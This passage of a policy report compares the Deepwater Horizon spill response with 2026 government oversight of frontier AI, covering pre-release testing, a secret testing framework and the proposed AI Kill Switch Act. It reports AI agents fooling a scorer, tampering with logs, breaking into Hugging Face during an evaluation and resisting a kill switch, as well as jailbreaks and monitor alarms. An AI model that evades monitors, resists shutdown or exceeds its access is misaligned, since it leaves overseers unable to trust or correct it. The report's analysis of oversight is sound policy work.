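Responders insisted that the low figure did not affect the clean-up, which they had scaled to the worst case. The figure probably did more damage to the effort to stop the leak. In early May, BP predicted that its containment dome would capture about 85% of the oil, although the ship attached to it could process only 15,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of the actual flow. The dome clogged with icy methane compounds before anyone could test the prediction.

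BP then pushed a narrow tube into the end of the broken pipe and collected about 22,000 barrels through it over nine days. In late May it tried to stop the flow with a *top kill*, pumping heavy drilling mud into the well fast enough to force the oil back down. BP's vice president of engineering, Paul Tooms, told the commission's staff that the top kill was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were escaping. Government engineers had modelled it using the official estimate of 5,000 barrels a day. On May 26, the day the operation began, a BP engineer told a senior official that the limit was about 13,000. The official replied that the government was about to release a new estimate with a *lower* bound of 12,000 to 25,000. The operation went ahead, and three attempts in three days failed.

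BP then told the government that the attempt had failed most likely because the mud escaped sideways through *rupture disks*, weak points that engineers had built into the well's lining to relieve pressure. If so, closing the well from the top could drive oil through the same holes into the surrounding rock and up through the seabed, where containing it would be nearly impossible. Government scientists doubted parts of this analysis but accepted that the disks might have failed. According to *Stopping the Spill*, BP and the government therefore put off capping the well and concentrated on collecting the oil.

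Several government scientists later thought that the oil had simply been flowing too fast for the mud to stop it. If they are right, the low estimate led BP to try a repair that could not work and then to misread its failure as evidence against capping the well, which eventually worked. It is hard to say how long this delayed the capping. Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues (2012), in *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well*, recall the cap as a leading contender as soon as the top kill failed, and BP still had to prepare it.

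BP paid penalties for its statements about the flow more than two years later, too late to help the officials who had to approve the top kill in May 2010. According to the SEC (2012), the US markets regulator, BP told investors that 5,000 barrels a day were escaping when its own data showed potential flows of up to 146,000. BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle the charges. According to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, it also pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts, including obstruction of Congress, and a court sentenced it to pay $4 billion. One count concerned two communications to a member of Congress about flow estimates, according to BP's statement in Offshore Energy's *BP Pleads Guilty for Deepwater Horizon Accident*. Most of the other counts concerned the deaths of 11 people, so the $4 billion was not mainly a penalty for misleading anyone.

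### A science team that needed five weeks

On May 10 President Obama told his energy secretary, the physicist Steven Chu, to assemble a team of scientists. The team first met with BP two days later, 22 days after the blowout. Some members had worked on oil wells, but others had to learn deepwater engineering from scratch. Commission staff concluded that oversight was not effective until late May, about five weeks into the spill.

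Part of the delay came from poor coordination rather than a lack of expertise. Chu's team had no formal place in the chain of command. Engineers from the government's national laboratories worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters, and the regulators worked on the third. One MMS employee spent more than two months there without dealing with the engineers. BP answered questions but rarely volunteered data, so officials had to know what to ask for. The government teams had no formal way to request information until around mid-June.

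The government's relationship with BP changed on the night the top kill failed. BP's engineers were analysing the results behind closed doors when an MMS director and a Coast Guard admiral walked in and said they had a right to be there. From June 19, BP had to submit every containment decision for government review before acting. The government scientists also made BP fit the new cap with two pressure gauges accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch (psi), while the single gauge on the old equipment could be off by 400 psi.

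In *Applications of science and engineering to quantify and control the Deepwater Horizon* (2012), McNutt, Chu and colleagues say this vetting gave the government confidence in each step, but they ran the effort and so are not neutral. Tooms complained that theoretical scientists think about risk differently from engineers and had slowed the work. Some government engineers also resented pursuing the advisers' less practical ideas.

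An AI regulator could avoid much of this delay by choosing its outside scientists in advance. Before an emergency, they could settle questions about confidentiality and conflicts of interest, learn how each developer's systems work, and agree on how to request raw data. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A team formed only after the order was issued, and moving as fast as Chu's, would not have met the company before the order ended.

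Rival companies can supply experts, but their involvement also needs rules. During the spill, officials held conference calls with 30 or more people and no agenda, and they took the advice of BP's competitors "with a grain of salt". One industry participant said that colleagues worried about legal liability and that he rarely saw the confidential data he was supposed to comment on.

### Testing whether the well would hold

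By July 12 BP had bolted the new cap, a set of valves that could close the well completely, onto the old equipment. The plan was to close the valves briefly and watch the pressure. If the well was intact, oil pushing up from below would build up high pressure under the cap, but a leak into the rock would keep the pressure low.

Government scientists estimated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak before oil broke through the seabed, and officials set the limit at 20,000. Before the test, they and BP agreed what each result would mean:

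| Pressure after closing | Likely explanation | How long the well could stay shut |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | A serious leak | Up to 6 hours |
| 6,000–7,500 psi | A slower leak, or a reservoir that had lost more oil than expected | 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | The well is sound | At least 48 hours |

The government used its power to say no before the test started. On July 13, about two hours before BP was due to close the valves, Exxon and Shell raised risks that nobody had considered. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, postponed the test for a day while outside experts looked into them.

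BP shut the well on the afternoon of July 15, and the pressure settled at about 6,600 psi. One government scientist estimated from a model that 3,500 barrels a day might be leaking into the rock. Within an hour and a half, the science advisers agreed that BP should reopen the well, and apparently nobody at their meeting objected. BP wanted to keep it shut. The disagreement was settled by the protocol, after Admiral Kevin Cook reminded his colleagues that both sides had already agreed to allow 24 hours for a result in this range. Even at 3,500 barrels a day, the leak would have taken nearly six days to reach the government's limit.

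That evening Steve Hickman of the US Geological Survey photographed the pressure curve in Houston with his phone and sent it to a colleague in California, Paul Hsieh. BP had warned staff that the data were "market sensitive". Hsieh spent the night modelling the reservoir with MODFLOW, a program for simulating groundwater. Hickman and colleagues write that Hsieh treated the reservoir as a square block of rock with sealed sides, let 55,000 barrels a day flow out for 86 days, and then reduced the flow to zero in six steps to imitate the valves closing. He assumed no leak, and the model still produced a pressure close to 6,600 psi.

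This showed that a depleted reservoir could explain the reading, though it did not prove that the well was sound. The explanation depended on the flow rate. At 55,000 barrels a day, the reservoir had lost about 4.7 million barrels. At the old official figure of 5,000, it would have lost only 430,000, and the same model would have predicted a much higher pressure, so the reading would have made a leak look likely.

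The check was not fully independent, since BP had supplied the values for the rock and the oil. But government scientists had estimated the flow, and the pressure readings came from gauges they had insisted on. At the meeting the next morning, BP presented its own case for a depleted reservoir alongside Hsieh's. Participants disagree about which had more influence. BP's interpretation was correct, and the scientists had been wrong in their first reaction.

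### Why officials decided for hours at a time

Officials let the well stay shut after the first 24 hours, but they reviewed the decision every six hours, then every 12 and eventually every 24. They could rely on periodic reviews because a mistake would take time to become a disaster. A leak slower than 20,000 barrels a day would stay within the agreed limit for 24 hours. The scientists also expected any new path through the rock to close if BP reopened the cap quickly enough.

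On the second day the pressure rose more slowly than Hsieh's model had predicted, which revived fears of a leak. According to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Uncharted Waters*, Peter Flemings, a geoscientist on the team, concluded from BP's seismic data that the reservoir was long and narrow, not square. With that correction, the model matched the pressure readings again. Ships also surveyed the rock up to four times a day, looking for pockets of oil. The surveys could miss a pocket of up to about 14,000 barrels, but finding none in 11 days meant that any leak had to be slower than about 1,300 barrels a day. The well stayed shut until BP began filling it with mud and cement on August 3.

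A short order makes officials review the evidence again, whereas the Commerce Department could have left its June 2026 order in place indefinitely without another review. The FRONTIER Act would put time limits on emergency orders, but a company's incentive to share data depends on what happens when an order expires. At the well, the default was to reopen, which most of the scientists thought safer. BP wanted the well to stay shut, so it had a strong reason to supply data. When an order against an AI model expires, the model becomes available again. A developer could benefit from answering slowly, so an agency would need a way to extend the order if the developer held back data.

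### Where the comparison with AI fails

BP and the government agreed on what a pressure reading of 6,600 psi meant, even when they disagreed about its cause. There is no comparable unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. The draft jailbreak scale that Anthropic published in 2026 relies on assessors' judgement, so two honest assessors could score the same jailbreak differently.

Hsieh could also calculate how a sound well should behave, because the physics of fluids moving through rock is well established. No comparable theory predicts how a safe model will respond to a new attack. A model under test, unlike a pressure gauge, may also interfere with the measurement. OpenAI's test agents, for example, set out to fool an automated scorer and tampered with their logs. An AI science team could still agree in advance which tests to run and how to respond to each result, but it would have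 less reason to trust a result that showed no problem.

BP had reasons to understate how much oil was escaping, but both it and the government wanted to stop the leak. An AI developer under a shutdown order usually wants to end the shutdown, so its interests conflict with the agency's over the shutdown itself as well as over reporting the facts. The well was also in one place and could be closed with one cap. If someone has copied a model's weights, switching off the developer's servers leaves the copy running, and data from those servers won't show that it exists.

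## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The scientists who checked BP's data in 2010 began learning about the well three weeks after it blew out. A government that tests AI models before their release can avoid much of that delay, because when an emergency comes it already has staff who have used the model, records of how well its safeguards held up, and contacts among the engineers who built it. The United States and Britain both have government bodies that do this testing, but they depend on developers agreeing to take part.

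### What the two testing bodies can see

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

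Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see the most that a jailbreak could unlock. A tester who has only the public version may not be able to tell a weak model from a well-guarded one.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also receives models before launch. It spent five months building and securing a test called Zero Energy, in which an AI attacks the simulated network of a fictional company. In December 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the usual safeguards were off. The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". An official would know from this result that the model can do at least this much, but the test can no longer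 measure how much more the model or its successor could do.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. CAISI's leadership has also changed repeatedly. Its new director was a former Anthropic researcher, and in April, days after he started, the White House asked him to resign. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

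Neither body can require a developer to share a model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports in September that the British institute would not get the two companies' new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI seems to have reversed its refusal, since the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, which it could hardly have done without the company's help. American policy may have contributed to the refusals. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the US government's new testing framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which outsiders cannot determine.

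Testing a model also leaves out much of what an official needs to know in an emergency, such as who has been using the model, where copies of the weights are, and what the developer changed last week. CAISI's work on dangerous capabilities concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only the final result can miss a huge mistake along the way. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

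### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on AI testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ten days before Commerce acted against Anthropic. It gave agencies 60 days to create classified benchmarks for models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, would use the benchmarks to decide which models count as covered.

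The order gave the lead role to the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks. Commerce, acting through NIST, would serve only as a consultant, although CAISI was already testing models.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to those partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. A May draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

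The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce could use export controls against Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have set up a mandatory scheme without a statute anyway.

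### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House finished the framework by early August and has kept it confidential. Companies don't have to say whether they took part, and nobody has to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". Semafor's *View* notes that people familiar with the framework told Politico it covers only the top models from US developers.

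The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). In late October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

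In the week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI's internal testing continued, according to the Wall Street Journal report that described the instruction, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials resented Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible.

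Despite the halt, CAISI published an assessment on July 17 of GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to analyse its break-in (NIST, 2026). But in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. The restriction may apply mainly to American models, which a US emergency order can most easily reach.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the government slowed the release of an OpenAI model without issuing an order. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI released the model at the officials' request to around 20 companies on June 26 and told the government who they were. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer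 questions, a source told Axios. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

This was a much better way to share information than the phone calls of June 12. The testers had the model, and engineers who could explain it were in the same city. Restricting a new product also did less damage than withdrawing one that customers had already built into their work.

But OpenAI was hardly free to refuse, because officials had just forced a rival's best models off the market and might have done the same to GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it was cooperating because this looked like the strongest path to a wider release, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. A White House official later told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That accurately describes the executive order, but it leaves open what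 officials would have done if OpenAI had launched on its own schedule.

The two weeks of testing also coincided with trouble inside OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | Release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's internal tests |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Around 20 companies get access | |
| June 27 | | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, which staff trace to agents moving through OpenAI's network |
| July 5 | | Another alert; the evaluation continues |
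| July 9 | Public launch | |
| July 11 | | Agents, some of them running GPT-5.6 Sol, begin breaking into Hugging Face |

There is no public sign that CAISI heard about either alert. An engineer in Washington could have answered every question honestly without mentioning the alerts or even knowing about them. CAISI was testing a model for release, while the danger that month came from what OpenAI's agents were doing inside the company.

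### Licensing without a licence

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the government can punish a company that turns down a request, as it did with export controls in June. Every other developer has seen this happen, so they will wait for approval that no law requires. Officials also help choose who gets early access. The think tank warns that this could let a president favour a political party or a company in which he has invested, but gives no evidence that one has done so.

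People closer to the administration have similar worries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system an involuntary licensing regime. David Sacks, who had publicly defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the GPT-5.6 request that restricting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

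GPT-5.6 supports the licensing argument better than Fable 5 does. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release, so Commerce was not punishing the company for staying out of the programme. Anthropic's experience suggests instead that taking part gives a developer little protection afterwards.

In some ways a real licence would suit developers better, because it would come with published conditions and a right of appeal. De Mooy (2026) found no public answer in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* on what counts as a covered model, when the 30 days begin, what happens when they run out, or how a developer could contest a decision. Roughly 100 organisations have early access, under unpublished criteria. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" and blamed a failure to prepare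 and hire experts.

The White House has said little in defence of the secrecy. The fullest case for it comes from a Semafor columnist, who argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, for both attack and defence, and that any government would want to keep this private. He also doubts that there is much to hide, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. Another reason for secrecy is that a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them.

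These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, but not hiding the whole process. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published encryption thresholds in its export rules, such as key length in bits, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

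If officials can't show a benchmark result to the developer or outside experts during an emergency, nobody outside government can point out a mistake in it. Anthropic complained in June that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and a classified test could leave another developer with even less evidence.

### Why a tested model still went offline

The case of Fable 5 weakens the argument for relying on testing before release. Government testers helped attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic. Commerce still ordered the model offline three days after its release.

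Perhaps the testers missed something, since Amazon reported its jailbreak two days after launch. But even careful testers will miss some jailbreaks, because the public soon spends far more hours attacking a model than any test team can. Suppose that people find a jailbreak about once in every 1,000 hours of trying. The chance that testers find none in 3,000 hours is

e^(−3,000/1,000) = e^(−3) ≈ 5%.

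So even a clean test of that length, one that found nothing, would only just rule out a flaw that people find this often, at the usual 95% standard. If outsiders spent 10,000 hours attacking the model in its first few days, they would find the flaw about ten times on average. These numbers are invented, but they show why a clean test doesn't guarantee a first week without jailbreaks.

A test of a model's safeguards loses much of its value once somebody reports a way past them, but a test of the model without them stays useful. If CAISI had measured what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards and run the same tasks on rival models, it could have quickly estimated how much Amazon's technique added. CAISI had the experience to do this and was probably better placed than any other civilian agency.

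The failure seems to have been mostly that the testers' knowledge didn't reach the people who decided. When Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to Congress, he did not say that CAISI had examined the Amazon report before the order. CAISI was also losing influence at the time. The executive order had given other agencies the lead on testing, and officials told CAISI to stop publishing only days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The Atlantic Council recounts that a White House official described export controls as the final option after hours of pleading with Anthropic. CAISI could have used those hours to run Amazon's prompts on other models. Steptoe notes that Commerce later used its testers to test Anthropic's new filter.

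This judgement could be wrong, because the government has not published its results for Fable 5. The testers may have warned about weaknesses unknown to outsiders. Officials may also have had good results but not known how to act on them, since nobody had agreed in advance which findings would justify a shutdown. Before they closed the valves on the well, BP and the government had settled the equivalent question. The classified benchmarks could help, but the executive order uses them to decide which models the framework covers, not how to respond to a jailbreak.

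Commerce could fix part of the problem by requiring a short written opinion from CAISI before any emergency order against a model. A deadline of a few hours would keep this step from holding up urgent cases.

### Mandatory review by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make testing compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them and before deploying substantially modified versions. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

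According to MeriTalk, the review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

The bill would give officials some of the information that CAISI's tests leave out, especially the developer's own safety results. Reviewing modified models would keep the government's knowledge reasonably current. The deadline protects developers from an indefinite review, and De Mooy likewise wants release to be the default when the deadline passes. However, a developer could then gain by answering questions slowly. The regulations could prevent this by starting the review period only when the developer has submitted everything.

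Pre-release testing is harder to apply to repairs. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to block the Amazon jailbreak, it changed the safeguards of a model it wanted to return to the market. If such a change counted as a substantial modification, a developer might have to wait up to 60 days to release a fix. The regulations would need a faster route for changes that only strengthen safeguards, and someone would have to check that a change does only that.

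Commerce would also have to define which models the law covers. Earlier rules and proposals used the amount of training computation, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in the United States and 10²⁵ in the EU. De Mooy likes this measure as a first screen because a developer knows the figure before training starts. But later training can add dangerous abilities with little extra computation, so she would pair the threshold with tests of what the model can do.

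Even a strict version of the bill would probably have missed the July intrusion, because a research prototype carried out most of it. A review that begins when a company prepares to release a model comes too late to catch what the model does while the company is still using it internally.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

Government inspectors based permanently at AI companies could see what happens before release. Kwon and Casper note that federal inspectors already work on site in the US nuclear industry, with real-time monitoring data. An inspector at OpenAI with access to the alarms could have seen the June 27 alarm without waiting for staff to decide it was worth reporting. At Cruise, an inspector in the right chat channel could have read at 3:45am that the car had dragged a woman, almost eight hours before the company met the DMV. On the night of June 12, an inspector at Anthropic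 could have checked whether foreign engineers had lost access to the models.

Inspectors stationed at a company also need the skill to judge its technical decisions. The offshore drilling regulator had people in BP's headquarters during the 2010 spill, but they could not tell whether the company's plans would work. Nuclear inspectors can compare many readings with a written limit, while AI companies have few agreed limits of that kind. Skilled inspectors would also be expensive. If each cost $400,000 a year, placing two at each of five developers would cost $4 million a year, or 40% of CAISI's budget.

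Inspectors may also grow too close to the company. Economists and political scientists call it *regulatory capture* when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A resident inspector would depend on the company's engineers for explanations, eat lunch with them and perhaps hope for a better-paid job there, so the company could gain influence without offering a bribe. On June 27, an inspector who trusted the staff on call might have agreed with them that the evaluation could continue.

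A captured inspector may be worse than none, because officials would treat the inspector's word as independent. In the invented example with a 10% chance of danger, the developer's own "safe" lowers that chance to 9.5%. If an inspector simply repeated it, the chance would still be 9.5%, but an official who mistook this for a clean independent test would think it was 2.4%.

The agency could move inspectors to a different company every few years, bar them from taking jobs at companies they have inspected, and have a second team repeat some of their checks. With each rotation, it would lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes a resident inspector useful. It would lose even more by refusing to hire people from industry. In April, the White House removed CAISI's director, who had worked at Anthropic. Some officials attributed the removal to the White House's feud with the company. Two months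 later, the White House needed to understand one of Anthropic's models and no longer had his knowledge of the company, though officials who distrusted Anthropic might not have believed him.

Inspectors can be too close to politicians as well. According to the Associated Press, officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the staff's findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring CAISI more money and attention. Inspectors could send each written finding to their agency and a congressional committee at the same time, which would make it harder for the company or the White House to soften the finding.

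## The AI Kill Switch Act and government checks that a shutdown has happened

Published accounts of the June 2026 order mention no inspection of Anthropic. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now in Congress, would make inspection compulsory. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9917. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI model. The company would confirm that it had obeyed, and the government would then have to check.

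The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The company would build and operate the switch. The department would have no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill covers a model if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a model to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and then every year.

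The $100 million cost threshold corresponds to roughly 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is between the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the American one of 10²⁶. This estimate assumes that an hour on one AI chip costs $3, so $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of a model of a given size could fall below the threshold, and the law would no longer cover it unless the Secretary adjusts the figure.

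The revenue test has a gap for new models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department acted, so it had earned nothing in 2025. Anthropic would have been exempt if "such technology" means the particular model, but its earlier products would count if the phrase means expensive AI models in general. The sponsors must have intended the second reading, because the press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as an answer to the June dispute. The Secretary could settle the phrase's meaning by rule, but would still need the company's accounts to learn what one model earned, especially if customers pay a single subscription for several.

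### The abilities a company would have to maintain

The Act would require a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that rely on it to a backup or an earlier version.

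The June order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from its other users, so it cut off everyone. If a company had already built a way to disable one capability, an official could order exactly that. But the official would usually still rely on the developer to say which capability was dangerous.

Emergency shutdown systems are common in other industries. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where standardised safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. AI companies have few agreed danger levels that could trigger a switch automatically, so people would have to decide when to use it.

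The bill requires companies to maintain these abilities but does not require them to show that the abilities work. A drill would be an easy way to check. Inspectors could pick a minor model, ask the company to stop it for ten minutes and watch what happens. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, an OpenAI agent once failed to respond to a "kill switch", got past several fail-safes and stopped only when people intervened manually. This account is second-hand and gives little detail, but a drill is meant to find this sort of failure before an emergency.

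### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
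- The developer loses control, meaning that the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Outsiders can count deaths and estimate damage, but they could rarely detect the other incidents without the developer's records. FindLaw asks how anyone would know if models became very good at concealment. In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents tampered with their own logs, and the public learned of this in August only because OpenAI had let outside researchers examine its records. The bill gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but a developer that never looks for concealment would have none to report.

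Whether an event counts as loss of control also depends on what the developer intended, and the best evidence of that is in the developer's training methods and instructions to the model. The definition is broad enough that it might cover a coding assistant that deletes a customer's files to finish a job. This gives the Secretary a lot of discretion and the developer plenty of room to argue that the model was only doing its task badly.

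An incident must also occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because testers provoke models into bad behaviour every day, and a company that had to report each case might do less testing. But it could also exclude the July intrusion, which OpenAI said "occurred during an internal evaluation", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such a case, since the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

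There is a good argument that the bill would have covered the incident. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's production servers. On this reading, the agents left the test when they got onto the internet. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have truthfully replied that its evaluation was still running. The first reading seems better, but an official might have spent the first day of the emergency arguing about it with OpenAI's lawyers. Congress could fix this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

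The June jailbreak fits the definition even less well. Amazon's researchers found it by attacking Fable 5, and nobody showed that the model had pursued a goal of its own. The sponsors claim in their press release that the bill addresses the problems caused by both events, but the Secretary might have had no power to act in either case.

The draft's timing may explain the mismatch. The copy on Lieu's website is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the drafters probably wrote the exclusion before they had heard of a test that escaped. The date also weakens the criticism that the bill was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident", a concern reported in the libertarian magazine Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

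The Secretary also could not order a shutdown until an incident had happened, even if one looked likely. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the bill mentions credible risk only when it describes the abilities that companies might have to build.

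### From the order to the inspection

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The bill does not require a written order, set a standard of proof or entitle the developer to see the evidence, so a company could again have to respond to a phone call.

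However, CISA would have better ways to get facts than the ones officials used in June. It could subpoena documents and make people testify under oath, which would make a deliberate lie a crime.

"As soon as practicable" after receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, tell users and operators how the order might affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. Investigators could examine the preserved records later, and the shutdown would be reversible because the company would keep a working copy of the model.

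After a developer confirms that it has complied, the Secretary would have to verify this "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". The bill would require a check after every confirmation, whereas US car makers certify their own products and the regulator tests only a selection of them.

The duty to verify has several weak points:

- It begins when the company confirms. If the company never does, CISA could still investigate, but the bill would not oblige it to.
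- Verification has no deadline. CISA could take a month to check an order that mattered for a day.
- CISA could rely on telemetry alone, and the developer's own systems produce the telemetry.
- A technical defect that breaks the law does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

The 30-day allowance is reasonable for a company still building its switch, but it applies to the whole bill, including emergency orders. A developer that left some servers running by mistake could have 30 days to stop them without penalty, which is longer than the 18 days the June order lasted.

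A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. Silence would count as a refusal. The model would stay off in the meantime, so a company that petitioned at the last moment might wait a week for an answer from the same official who had issued the order. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

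### Following one order through

If the Secretary orders a developer to stop all inference of a model, the order should identify the model's weights as well as the product. An order that named only Fable 5, for example, would have left the same weights running in another product, Mythos 5.

| What would have to be true | Evidence | Who controls the evidence | What remains unprovable |
|---|---|---|---|
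| The public service has stopped | Requests to M fail | Anyone with an account | That no other product uses the same weights |
| M has stopped on the developer's servers | Records of which jobs ran on which chips | The developer | That the records are complete |
| M has stopped on rented servers | Bills, usage records and network traffic | Cloud companies | Which model a busy server is running |
| Customers with their own copy have stopped | Customers' logs and statements | The customers | That every customer's statement is accurate |
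| Staff no longer use M internally | Access logs and sworn testimony | The developer and its employees | That nobody has used M outside the logged systems |
| No other copy is running | Lists of stored files and records of transfers | The developer and its storage providers | That no unrecorded copy exists |

An official with a subscription could check the first row in a minute. Rented servers would take longer to check, but the cloud companies could give CISA evidence that is outside the developer's control. Customers' own machines are harder because, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains, stopping a model there requires some form of remote access. Mondaq adds that nearly all AI systems currently run in external data centres, so cutting off access there would usually be effective.

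The last row is the hardest to check, since no inspection can prove that there are no unrecorded copies. The bill requires the company to keep a copy, so storing one would not break the order. Inspectors would have to show that nobody was running any of the copies.

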